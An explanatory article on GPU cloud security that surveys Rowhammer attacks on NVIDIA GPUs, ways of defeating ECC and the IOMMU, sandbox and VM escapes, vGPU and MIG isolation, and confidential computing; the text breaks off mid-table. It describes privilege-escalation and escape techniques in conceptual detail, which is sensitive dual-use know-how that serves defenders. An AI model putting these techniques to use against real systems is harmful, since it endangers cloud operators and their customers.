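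### Getting past the IOMMU

An attacker who controls a GPU's page tables can also point them at the host's memory. The IOMMU is supposed to contain the damage by limiting which parts of that memory the GPU can use. Without it, the attacker can read and change all of the host's memory.

With the IOMMU on, the GPU can still write to the buffers it shares with its driver. One of these holds messages from the GPU's management processor, the GSP. The driver copies each message into a private buffer in the host's kernel, which the GPU can't reach directly. The driver didn't check the length given in the message, so a false length made it write past the end of the private buffer and overwrite pointers that it used later. Lin and colleagues used those pointers to change kernel memory and give their program administrator rights.

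The IOMMU had worked correctly. It controls where the GPU may write, but it doesn't check whether the contents are safe. The driver is supposed to do that, and the researchers found dozens of places where it used values from the GPU without checking them. NVIDIA's developers had presumably assumed that only trusted firmware would write those values.

The takeover worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server GPU, where the researchers simulated the bit flips because neither card had shown any real ones. The driver's weakness therefore doesn't depend on the type of memory, and an attacker who took over the GPU in some other way could exploit it too.

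The attack only works if the attacker knows certain kernel addresses, which the researchers assumed would come from a separate leak. It also leaves the GPU needing a reset, although the host keeps running.

NVIDIA could fix this part in software by having the driver copy each message and check the copy before using it. The Toronto team reported the problem on 11 November 2025. NVIDIA said it might update its security notice on Rowhammer, which suggests it saw the issue mainly as a memory problem. That view seems too narrow, because checking the messages would protect the host even on a card with vulnerable memory.

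### GDDRHammer

Two other teams published page-table attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, at about the same time as GPUBreach. Both need the IOMMU to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) says this is the default in the BIOS, the firmware that sets up a computer's hardware at startup. Turning the IOMMU on is therefore worthwhile, even though GPUBreach can bypass it.

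The main contribution of *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, was to test many more cards than GPUHammer, which had found flips on only one. That card might have been unusually prone to them. Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000 cards and found flips on 16. They found none on eight cards of the newer RTX 6000 Ada model.

GDDRHammer also produced more flips, partly by hammering the rows on both sides of the target row. The vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte of memory tested, with a range of 233 to 4,051. An attacker who gets a less vulnerable card may need much longer to find a usable flip.

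Once the attacker has found one, the rest of the attack is quick. In 100 trials, Hu and colleagues gained access to all of the host's memory in 63 seconds on average. To make the result easy to check, they had their test victim print the location of its secret. A real attacker would have to search for it.

Turning off unified virtual memory would block the method GPUBreach uses to place page tables, but it would probably not stop GDDRHammer, which places them by mapping the same physical memory to many addresses.

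### How error correction can fail

None of these attacks worked when error-correcting code (ECC) memory was switched on. ECC stores extra bits with the data, and each extra bit records whether a certain group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When the GPU reads the data, it checks each group against its extra bit, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit has flipped.

NVIDIA doesn't publish its exact method, but a simplified example with five checks illustrates the idea. Bit A belongs to checks 1, 2 and 3; bit B to 1, 2 and 4; bit C to 1, 3 and 5; and bit D to 1, 4 and 5. Flipping a bit changes the results of its three checks, and two changes to the same check cancel out.

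| Bits that flip | Checks that fail | What the ECC does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | Recognises A and corrects it |
| A and B | 3, 4 | Detects an error it can't correct |
| A, B and C | 1, 4, 5 | "Corrects" D, so four bits are now wrong |

Two flips make an even number of checks fail, which no single flip can do, so the ECC detects that more than one bit has flipped. Three flips can make the same checks fail as a single flip of a different bit. The ECC then changes that correct bit and reports a successful repair.

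NVIDIA's ECC seems to protect each group of 16 bytes separately, so an attacker needs several flips in the same group to defeat it. GPUHammer produced eight flips across four banks, which made this very unlikely, and NVIDIA had good reason to recommend ECC afterwards. The Hacker News' *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC and said the risk depended on the memory, the system's design and its settings.

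### GPUThor

The Toronto team's next attack flipped so many bits that several flips in one group were fairly common. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUThor* that earlier GPU attacks spent most of their effort on decoys, because they opened the decoy rows about as often as the important ones. Opening the important rows more often is difficult because the GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row. GPUThor avoids this merging and opens the important rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

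The researchers hammered four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off:

| Card | Flips found | Flips per GB | Groups with two flips | Groups with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |

On the same A6000, GPUThor caused about 2,600 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. The paper's higher figure, up to 23,500 times as many, compares results from different cards. With ECC off, GPUThor cut the time for a complete takeover of that A6000's host from 22 hours to about one minute.

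The researchers could test GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack takes over the host on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000.

The A6000 had 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, or about one per hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and required a reset. An attacker could therefore keep interrupting other users' work without taking over anything. After nine such errors in one bank, which took 18 hours, the card also marked itself as defective. A dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

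Even these detected errors can let an attacker take over the host. NVIDIA's GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs after an uncorrectable error, and until then it keeps using the damaged page table. Lin and colleagues prepared a second page table where the damaged entry would point, then changed the host's memory in under a millisecond. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable. This method works only when the IOMMU is off, because there isn't time for the longer attack on the driver that would otherwise be needed.

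A three-bit error gives the attacker more time because the GPU can treat it as successfully corrected and keep running. The researchers found one such error with ECC on. They could then use GPUBreach's attack on the driver, which gave them administrator rights even with the IOMMU on.

Finding suitable bit flips took about four days of hammering, and the final attack took less than two minutes. The attacker was the only user of the GPU, which made it easier to predict where data would go. Flips occur in different places on different cards, so an attacker may have to repeat the search each time the cloud provider assigns a new card.

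This is strong evidence that ECC can fail, but it doesn't show that takeovers would be common with both ECC and the IOMMU on, because the result depends on a single three-bit error on one card. The A5000 produced two such errors with ECC off, so it may be easier to attack, but nobody has tested it with ECC on.

### Which GPUs are vulnerable

Researchers have reported bit flips on at least five models of discrete NVIDIA GPU: the four that GPUThor tested and the RTX 3060, a consumer card that GeForge tested. All five belong to the Ampere generation, introduced in 2020, and use GDDR6 memory. Tests found no flips on other GPUs with GDDR6, including the A10, which is also an Ampere model, so the type of memory alone is not enough to tell whether a card is vulnerable.

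| Memory | GPUs with flips | GPUs without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, RTX 3060 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, newer Ada workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

(Hu and colleagues describe the memory on their Ada cards as GDDR6X, while the GPUThor paper appears to list it as GDDR6.)

NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30, both of which use HBM. The researchers can't tell why. HBM may need more hammering, or its built-in defences may work differently. Some versions of HBM also correct errors inside the memory chips, which could hide single flips.

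HBM isn't immune in principle. According to Lin and colleagues, laboratory tests with special equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 openings. The papers on GPUHammer, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GPUThor report no tests of GDDR7 or of HBM3, the type of memory in NVIDIA's H100. ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* therefore overstates the evidence when it says GPUs with HBM or the newer GDDR7 "currently appear immune". NVIDIA also advises using ECC on the A100, H100 and B200, according to ITdaily's list.

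The A100 and later server GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to disrupt other users. They still can't reliably detect three flips in one group. The GPUThor paper therefore warns that a takeover could work on them, but an attacker would first have to cause the flips, and nobody has shown how. It is also unknown whether GPUBreach works on a GPU divided with MIG or running in confidential computing mode.

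These studies didn't test AMD's or Intel's graphics cards. The A6000 cards had memory chips from Samsung, which other companies can also buy, so the weakness may not be limited to NVIDIA's products. Researchers demonstrated a related problem in phones in 2018, when they used a phone's built-in GPU to flip bits in the memory it shares with the CPU.

### NVIDIA's advice and its costs

NVIDIA published new advice in August 2026, four months after the Toronto team told it about GPUThor. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. This is sensible, because using ECC with the IOMMU leaves only the rare three-bit errors as a demonstrated way to take over the host.

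OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, told its members that GPUThor has no CVE number. A security scanner that looks only for CVE numbers would miss it. The Next Web reported that the GPUThor researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November, so operators can't rely on the method staying difficult to copy.

ECC uses about 6% of the memory on GDDR6 cards. In GPUHammer's tests on the A6000, it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and cut memory bandwidth by up to 12%. For a company that rents GPUs to strangers, blocking the easier attacks is worth these losses. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on these cards. Customers can't follow NVIDIA's advice to turn ECC on if their provider doesn't let them change the setting.

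Monitoring helps too, but an attacker can avoid some of the warning signs. A sudden rise in corrected errors may reveal hammering, though the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Ordinary users can also read the counter, so an attacker can use it to check when a flip has occurred. A three-bit error looks like a successful correction, so it won't stand out from real corrections.

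NVIDIA could make attacks harder by keeping page tables permanently away from users' data or placing them at random locations. Restricting the small memory pages that GPUBreach uses would also help, but could make some transfers between the CPU and GPU up to 256 times slower. A complete solution probably needs new hardware, such as memory that counts how often each row is opened and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. An update can't add this to existing cards, but a driver update could add the missing checks on messages from the GPU.

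## Sandboxes, virtual machines and partitioned GPUs

Updates repair only the flaws that someone has already found and reported. To protect against the others, operators put a barrier between each customer's job and the rest of the server. The main difference between these barriers is how much of the host's software a job can still reach:

| Arrangement | Host software a job can reach | What a flaw in NVIDIA's kernel driver puts at risk |
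|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Linux kernel and NVIDIA's driver | The host |
| gVisor sandbox | gVisor's own kernel and part of NVIDIA's driver | The host, if gVisor passes on the faulty call |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Hypervisor | That virtual machine |
| Virtual machine with a share of a GPU | Hypervisor and NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager | That virtual machine, and the host if the manager has the same flaw |
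| Separate server for each customer | Only that customer's own | That customer's server |

### gVisor's list of permitted calls

gVisor runs a program on a kernel of its own, called the sentry, which is an ordinary process on the host. When the program makes a system call, the sentry handles it in place of the host's kernel. The sentry sometimes needs the host's help, but a Linux filter limits the calls it can make. Most flaws in the host's kernel are therefore out of reach, even for an attacker who has taken over the sentry.

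GPUs are harder to support this way, because gVisor would have to reproduce NVIDIA's whole driver. It uses a go-between called nvproxy instead. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design proposal, describes how a request gets through:

1. The program sends an ioctl to what looks like NVIDIA's device file.
2. The sentry copies the request into its own memory, along with any data the request points to. It can do this only for commands its developers have added, so it refuses all others.
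3. The sentry replaces the program's memory addresses with its own and sends the request to NVIDIA's driver on the host.
4. When the driver replies, the sentry copies the results back to the program.

gVisor's developers decided which commands to add by running many GPU programs and noting which commands the programs needed. By default, gVisor allows only the commands that CUDA and basic monitoring tools use. An operator has to turn on graphics or video support separately, and the developers warn that doing so exposes more of the host's driver.

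The list has to match the driver version because NVIDIA can change the layout of a request between versions. If a request used to contain a size followed by a memory address, and a new driver puts another number between them, a sentry using the old layout will treat that number as the address. The call will probably fail, or the driver may receive unintended data. gVisor therefore requires an exact version match.

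gVisor supports the driver versions that Google offers on its Kubernetes service, and drops old ones when Google does. This could be awkward in an emergency. If NVIDIA releases a security fix in a version that gVisor doesn't know yet, an operator may have to choose between the fixed driver and the sandbox. Administrators can force gVisor to use another version's layouts, but its developers don't support this.

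The sentry can examine a whole request, but the Linux filter around the sentry checks only the ioctl's number. An attacker who took over the sentry could therefore use one of NVIDIA's general ioctls to send unlisted commands to the driver.

The 2023 proposal says NVIDIA's bulletins give too little detail to work out how many driver flaws the list blocks, and most of the bulletin entries described earlier are still short. But gVisor may make a flaw harder to exploit even when it passes on the call that triggers it. Quarkslab's exploit had to fill freed kernel memory with its own data, and used a webcam's buffers to do so. A program inside gVisor can make few calls to the host's kernel, so it has fewer ways to do this. Nobody seems to have tested the exploit against gVisor.

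gVisor does nothing to separate GPU jobs from each other, and its designers said from the start that it wouldn't. Once a program has set up its queues, its commands go straight to the chip without passing through the sentry. gVisor also doesn't check which memory the GPU reads and writes. Rowhammer attacks like GPUHammer, which need only an ordinary CUDA program, should therefore work as well inside the sandbox as outside it.

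### Why the sandbox didn't stop a container escape

The 2024 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit affected gVisor because gVisor relies on the toolkit to put NVIDIA's libraries in the container before the sandboxed program starts. gVisor's developers considered reproducing the toolkit's work inside gVisor, but this would have made some steps harder, such as updating the container's list of libraries.

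When a malicious image caused the toolkit to mount the host's files in the container, gVisor let the program read them. The sentry treated the files as part of the container because the toolkit had set what the container included. gVisor's documentation lists only the toolkit's older mode as supported, and that mode contained the flaw.

Wiz concluded that operators should assume any one layer has a flaw, and recommends separating customers with at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine. This is good advice for any service that runs strangers' code, though Wiz's example shows that a second layer helps only if an attacker who breaks through the first can't bypass it.

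NVIDIA also makes sandbox software, which has failed more directly. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in OpenShell that let a program escape the sandbox. Another flaw let the interface for setting up sandboxes accept forbidden input. Both flaws had a severity score of 9.9.

### Giving a virtual machine a whole GPU

With GPU passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a physical GPU to one virtual machine, called the guest. The guest loads its own copy of NVIDIA's driver and operates the card much as a physical computer would. The IOMMU lets the card access only the guest's memory.

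Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* explains that each sandbox has its own kernel, so it needs its own copy of NVIDIA's kernel modules, user-mode libraries and firmware. Users have to build this package with a script and turn on an experimental feature. Large clouds have used passthrough for longer, and gVisor's 2023 proposal notes that Google's cloud gives GPUs to virtual machines this way.

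An attacker who exploits the driver in such a guest gains control of the guest's kernel. This adds little if the guest belongs to one customer, because customers usually already have administrator rights in their own virtual machines. The exploit that IBM's researchers used to escape from a container would still work, but the attacker would end up in the virtual machine around the container. But if the provider runs several customers' containers in that virtual machine, all of them are at risk.

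With passthrough, customers who are slow to update their own drivers mostly endanger themselves, whereas one late driver update on a shared host endangers every customer. Passthrough should also work for other makers' accelerators, since the CPU and the hypervisor provide most of the isolation.

### What passthrough leaves shared

The guest controls its own driver, so a malicious customer can replace it and send any message to the GPU's firmware. If the attacker took over the firmware, the IOMMU should still stop the card from accessing other customers' memory. But the card will later be assigned to another customer, who could be affected if a firmware change persists. The driver loads the main management firmware each time it starts the card, so a change there shouldn't last, but a change to firmware stored permanently on the card could. NVIDIA's signature checks make such a change difficult,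 and none of the attacks described so far made one.

Before reassigning a card, the provider has to clear its memory and registers and restore its settings. The error correction setting survives a restart, so a provider that lets customers turn it off should check it afterwards. Some effects are harder to undo. The GPUThor attack made a card mark itself as defective, and the next customer would receive a damaged card. An attacker who has found a card's weak memory cells and later gets the same card again may be able to skip days of searching.

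Virtual machines on one server may also share NVLink connections, and *NVBleed* found a leak through these. Customers on different servers usually share a network, and NVIDIA makes some of the switches. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) describes a flaw in Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for network equipment. Devices use LLDP messages to announce themselves to their neighbours. An attacker without an account could overflow a buffer by sending a malformed LLDP message, and might then run code on the switch. Switches don't normally forward these messages, so the attacker would need a machine connected directly to the vulnerable switch. A hypervisor can stop its virtual machines from sending LLDP messages, but a customer who rents a whole physical server may have no such restriction.

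### PwnEscape

The hypervisor and the host's kernel are the most important things guests still share. In August 2026, Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code, offered $1 million in prizes to researchers who could break out of its sandboxes. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine run by Firecracker, open-source software from Amazon. Yibelo says in *PwnEscape* that his team at the security firm pwn.ai found a way in within three days.

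The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, was in the Linux kernel's networking code on the host, not in the hypervisor. A network packet carries a checksum, a number used to detect damage in transit. To save work, a guest can leave the checksum for the host to fill in and specify where it goes. The host checked the packet's header before following these instructions, so a guest could make it overwrite the header after the check. Later code relied on the altered values.

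The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a guest on Vercel's live service could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each packet and could keep sending packets. The researcher crashed a host and gained administrator control of one only on test machines set up to match Vercel's. Two packets could crash the host there, along with every sandbox on it. Vercel said that no report in its challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets.

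The fix adds a check at five places in the networking code so that a guest can't direct the checksum into the header. Its author describes it as "a defence in depth measure". It doesn't check every packet as it enters the kernel, so other ways of misusing the same instructions may remain.

An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the reasoning in the research, while people directed it and tested its findings on real kernels. Virtual machines have long been safer partly because few people had the skill to find escapes. That advantage will shrink if such tools become common, although defenders can also use them on the same code.

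### A flaw in the hypervisor itself

A month later, researchers disclosed an escape through KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that Oren Yomtov of Terra Security read about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside a virtual machine. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' data.

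KVM confines each guest to its own memory with a page table. Some hosts also support nested virtualization, which lets a guest run another virtual machine inside itself. When a certain reset stopped the inner machine, KVM failed to restore the outer guest's page-table pointer, which still led to memory that the kernel had freed. If the guest could get its own data into that memory, the processor would treat the data as a page table and give the guest access to any part of the host's memory.

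The bug resembles the dangling pointer Quarkslab found in NVIDIA's driver, and it also came from an incomplete fix. A 2022 fix for another nested-virtualization flaw missed this pointer, and the mistake stayed in Linux for almost four years.

The flaw affects only AMD hosts with nested virtualization enabled, and many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed had left it disabled. The Linux kernel's team scored the flaw at 8.8, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6 after considering only the risk of a crash. The higher score seems more accurate, given what the researchers read from a live server. They also changed the host kernel's memory, but only on their own server.

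Neither escape involved a GPU, but a GPU cloud with the same host software would have been just as exposed. Virtual machines still protect GPU jobs better than containers do, because an attacker who already has a driver exploit needs a second flaw to escape the virtual machine. Hypervisor flaws can also be quicker to fix. DigitalOcean fixed its servers with a live patch and told customers they didn't need to do anything. To update NVIDIA's driver, a provider normally has to move all jobs off a server first.

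### Virtual GPUs and CVE-2026-47574

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, or vGPU, lets several virtual machines share a card, which suits customers who don't need a whole GPU. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* explains that NVIDIA's current data-centre cards do this with SR-IOV, a standard that lets one physical device appear to the server as several. The hypervisor gives each virtual machine one of these virtual devices.

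NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager runs on the host and divides a card among guest virtual machines. Each guest usually gets a fixed amount of the card's memory and takes turns with the others on the card's cores. Routine work can go straight to the card, but the guest's driver also sends management requests to the manager. This gives the guest a way to send input to NVIDIA's software on the host, an exposure that passthrough avoids.

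Few outsiders can test this software because NVIDIA doesn't publicly distribute the driver that guests need. Cozystack reports that Talos Linux's developers declined to support virtual GPUs unless NVIDIA changed its terms or gave them a way to get the driver.

The risk became clearer with NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026), its most severe entry was CVE-2026-47574, a flaw in the Linux version of the manager with a score of 9.9. HardverFokusz.hu counts 76 high-severity and 37 medium-severity flaws in the rest of the bulletin. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) gives separate figures for the ordinary driver, so subtraction yields those for the vGPU software:

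| Software | Critical | High | Medium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display driver | 0 | 63 | 35 | 98 |
| vGPU software | 1 | 13 | 2 | 16 |

Fourteen of the 16 vGPU flaws were rated high or critical, compared with about two thirds of the driver flaws. One likely reason is that a flaw in the vGPU manager can let an attacker cross the boundary between a guest and its host, which raises the flaw's severity score.

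Neither outlet describes how CVE-2026-47574 works, but its score of 9.9 indicates that NVIDIA considers it reachable over a network. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, which NVIDIA generally uses, a flaw that needs local access can't score above 9.3, the score that PwnEscape received. The attack could involve a network service, or NVIDIA may count a customer who logs in to a rented virtual machine as a network attacker. Operators can't tell which from the score, so a firewall isn't a safe substitute for the update.

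The manager has had serious flaws, including a buffer overflow that GCVE recorded in 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* describes a later use-after-free that might let an attacker run code. Researchers find the same kinds of mistake in the ordinary driver. An operator who adopts virtual GPUs to contain driver flaws therefore relies on more code from the same company, and that code runs on the host.

### Multi-Instance GPU

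Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) does more of the dividing in hardware. On an A100 or H100 with 80 GB of memory, the smallest standard instance has one seventh of the available cores and about 10 GB. The chip routes each instance's memory requests to that instance's share of memory, and jobs in different instances can run at the same time.

MIG is designed to contain faults within an instance as well as protect customers from data theft. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service also keeps programs' memory separate, but according to gVisor's 2023 proposal, it doesn't isolate errors, so one program's fault can stop the others.

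However, MIG doesn't reduce the software a job can reach. Containers that use different instances still share the host's kernel driver, and an attacker who takes over that driver controls all the instances. Operators can give each instance to a separate virtual machine through NVIDIA's vGPU software, but then a job can reach the manager again. They may not be able to add gVisor either, because its documentation lists the device files that control access to MIG instances as unsupported.

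Software also has to set the boundaries between hardware partitions. Cybersecurity Help describes CVE-2026-24197, a flaw in how NVIDIA's driver and vGPU software set up MIG's memory routing when someone changes the partitions. A local user could corrupt data or make the system hang. Cybersecurity Help doesn't report that one customer could read another's memory, and changing partitions is normally an administrator's job, so the practical risk is probably small. An operator can lower it further by moving customers off a card before repartitioning it.

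### The price of separate hardware

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the vGPU manager and MIG as possible points of failure. It also prevents most of the timing leaks and bit-flip attacks between customers. Giving each customer a whole server also removes the shared hypervisor.

The cost of not sharing GPUs depends on how much of the hardware each customer would use. Seven customers who each need a small MIG instance could share one GPU, but would otherwise need seven. Lava's survey of exposed monitoring pages valued about 12,000 GPUs at $100 million, or roughly $8,000 each. At that price, the seven customers would need $56,000 of GPUs instead of $8,000, before counting servers and electricity. Cards that support MIG often cost more than that, so the difference could be larger.

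Renting whole servers is even more wasteful for small jobs. A customer who needs one GPU and rents a server with eight leaves seven idle, or 87.5% of the capacity. A company that trains a large model on hundreds of servers would fill them anyway, so separate hardware costs it almost nothing extra. Sharing a GPU can also waste memory. Seven of the smallest MIG instances on an 80 GB card use about 70 GB, leaving an eighth unused.

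Providers can reduce the cost by giving one customer a whole GPU for an hour and then passing it to the next. This keeps customers apart while their jobs run, but the provider has to clean the card more often, and every reset takes time away from paid work. Providers can also let teams from the same company share a GPU while keeping different companies apart.

Separate hardware is most justified where strangers can run their own GPU programs next to valuable models or private data. A service that runs only its own models has less reason to pay for it, because its users send text or images rather than programs. They can't call the driver or hammer memory unless they first find a way to run code, as Wiz did with Triton.

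Even a customer with a whole server depends on the provider's management software. NVIDIA's Infrastructure Controller, which automates the setup and reassignment of physical servers, contained a hard-coded password or key. Security NEXT reports that the September 2026 bulletin on this flaw also covered 13 others, including a missing login check on an important function, and that version 2.0 fixed them all. An attacker who took over such a tool might reach many customers' servers without escaping from any of them.

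## Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

A cloud provider can normally read everything its customers run, and so can anyone who takes over its hypervisor or management software. Sandboxes and separate hardware don't change this, because the provider controls them. Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's model and data even from the provider. NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

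The protected area is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the rest of the machine shouldn't be able to read or secretly change. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates three jobs: the cloud company runs the chip, the chip maker secures it and the customer controls the data. The hardware can also sign a statement of what it is and what software it runs. This process, called attestation, lets customers check a server before sending it anything secret.

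### Who the customer has to trust

This protection depends on the CPU as well as the GPU. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU encrypts that machine's memory with a key the hypervisor doesn't have. Intel's version of this technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protected area to the GPU.

*PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attestation for large AI models, assumes that the attacker controls the host, including every device outside the protected area. Gu and colleagues also consider attackers who replace the GPU's firmware or move the GPU to a different virtual machine. Customers can therefore distrust the provider's software, but they still depend on several other things:

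| Component | Does the customer have to trust it? |
|---|---|
| The customer's own software, and NVIDIA's driver and libraries in the virtual machine | Yes |
| The CPU and its security firmware | Yes |
| The GPU and its firmware | Yes |
| The host's operating system and hypervisor | No |
| PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU | No |

Confidential computing lets customers rely less on the cloud provider, but they rely more on NVIDIA and the CPU's maker because much of the trusted code is closed-source. It also doesn't guarantee that the service will keep running, since the provider can switch the server off.

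### Start-up and attestation

Gu and colleagues pieced together how an H100 starts in confidential mode:

1. NVIDIA's driver, running in the confidential virtual machine, supplies firmware for the GSP, the GPU's main management processor. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it.
2. The GPU turns on a firewall that blocks the host from most of its control registers and memory.
3. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret. From this they derive 44 session keys, which protect different kinds of commands, error reports and data transfers.
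4. The customer's software requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it.
5. If the report is valid, the customer can allow the GPU to start work.

To test the firewall, the researchers tried to read every control register from the host. About 8% of locations returned data in normal mode, compared with only 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. Some registers must stay open for basic management, but NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of them do, so outsiders can't tell whether all 1,042 are harmless.

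For attestation, NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to make a key, then signs its attestation report with that key. The measurements are hashes, short values that change if the firmware or a setting changes.

A verification program in the virtual machine follows a chain of certificates from the report back to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the report's measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware.

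A valid report shows that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware NVIDIA recognises, but that firmware can still have bugs. The checking program looks up the values for whichever firmware version is listed in the report, so an old version with a known flaw could pass unless NVIDIA has revoked it or the customer requires a newer one. Qualcomm's signal processors had a similar weakness because they accepted old libraries with valid signatures.

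Attestation can also fail without an attack. NVIDIA warns that a repair on some Hopper GPUs permanently disables faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements and can cause attestation to fail with certain 550-series drivers. Operators who get used to such false alarms may be tempted to ignore a real one.

### What is encrypted

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through staging buffers, areas of ordinary memory that the host can also read. To send a model's weights to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts them with a session key and copies the result to a staging buffer. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, decrypts it, checks that nobody has altered it and stores it in protected memory. Results come back the same way. Each side also counts the messages, and the count affects the encryption, so the receiver can detect when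 the host resends an old message.

Data in the GPU's own memory isn't encrypted. The firewall keeps the host out, and Gu and colleagues say the data has to be unencrypted for the GPU to use it. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) also describes the memory as fenced off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but this appears to be a mistake.

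The main difference between generations is how they treat traffic between GPUs:

| Generation | CPU to GPU | GPU memory | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted | Fenced off | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Fenced off | Encrypted |
| Rubin, in the Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Unclear | Encrypted |

(The entries for Rubin follow StorageReview's account of NVIDIA's launch, which says the system encrypts data on every connection.)

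Restricting access to the memory is reasonable on data-centre GPUs, because their high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the processor, and opening the package to read it would probably destroy the chip. This argument is weaker for the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card that also supports confidential computing, because its GDDR7 memory is in separate chips on the circuit board. None of this research involved trying to read data from those chips.

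On Hopper, a customer who wants several GPUs in confidential mode has to take a whole group of connected GPUs, because traffic between them isn't encrypted. Blackwell lets customers share a server. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines on separate pairs of GPUs in one B300 server, and each could see only its own pair.

Researchers found that attestation covers neither the host software that sets up the switches that connect the GPUs nor the routes it programs, so customers cannot verify either. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, but customers still depend on the provider to configure the switches correctly.

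### The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely affects calculations inside the GPU. Most of the cost comes from sending commands and data to it:

| Work | GPU | Speed lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | B300 | 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Serving language models at high load | B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Serving with unmodified software on one GPU | B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
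| Serving with well-configured software | B200 | About 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One model they tested needed about 185 commands for each step of its answer, which adds

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

A step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and about 50% longer with it. Bundling many commands into one removes most of this extra time. In a simplified test, it cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

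Copying data is also much slower in confidential mode. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second for a single program. Serving software usually saves time by copying data while the GPU calculates, but in confidential mode the copies have to wait for each other. Turning off one scheduling option in vLLM recovered 57% of the lost speed. A loader designed for confidential mode cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to about 8.

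Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and Blackwell has to encrypt that traffic.

Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown can be small. Many of Yin and Wang's figures also come from single runs. But the two studies agree that the main problem is software written for ordinary GPUs. An operator who turns on confidential mode without changing anything else could lose a third of the server's speed and reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth it.

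### Testing an undocumented system

To study confidential mode, Gu and colleagues added logging to NVIDIA's open kernel drivers and replaced the encryption library that CUDA uses with a version that recorded each call. They then inspected the staging buffers from the hypervisor, as a dishonest provider could. The tests used one H100 and a server with AMD's SEV-SNP.

The researchers identified six paths for data between the virtual machine and the GPU:

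| Path | What the host can learn or change |
|---|---|
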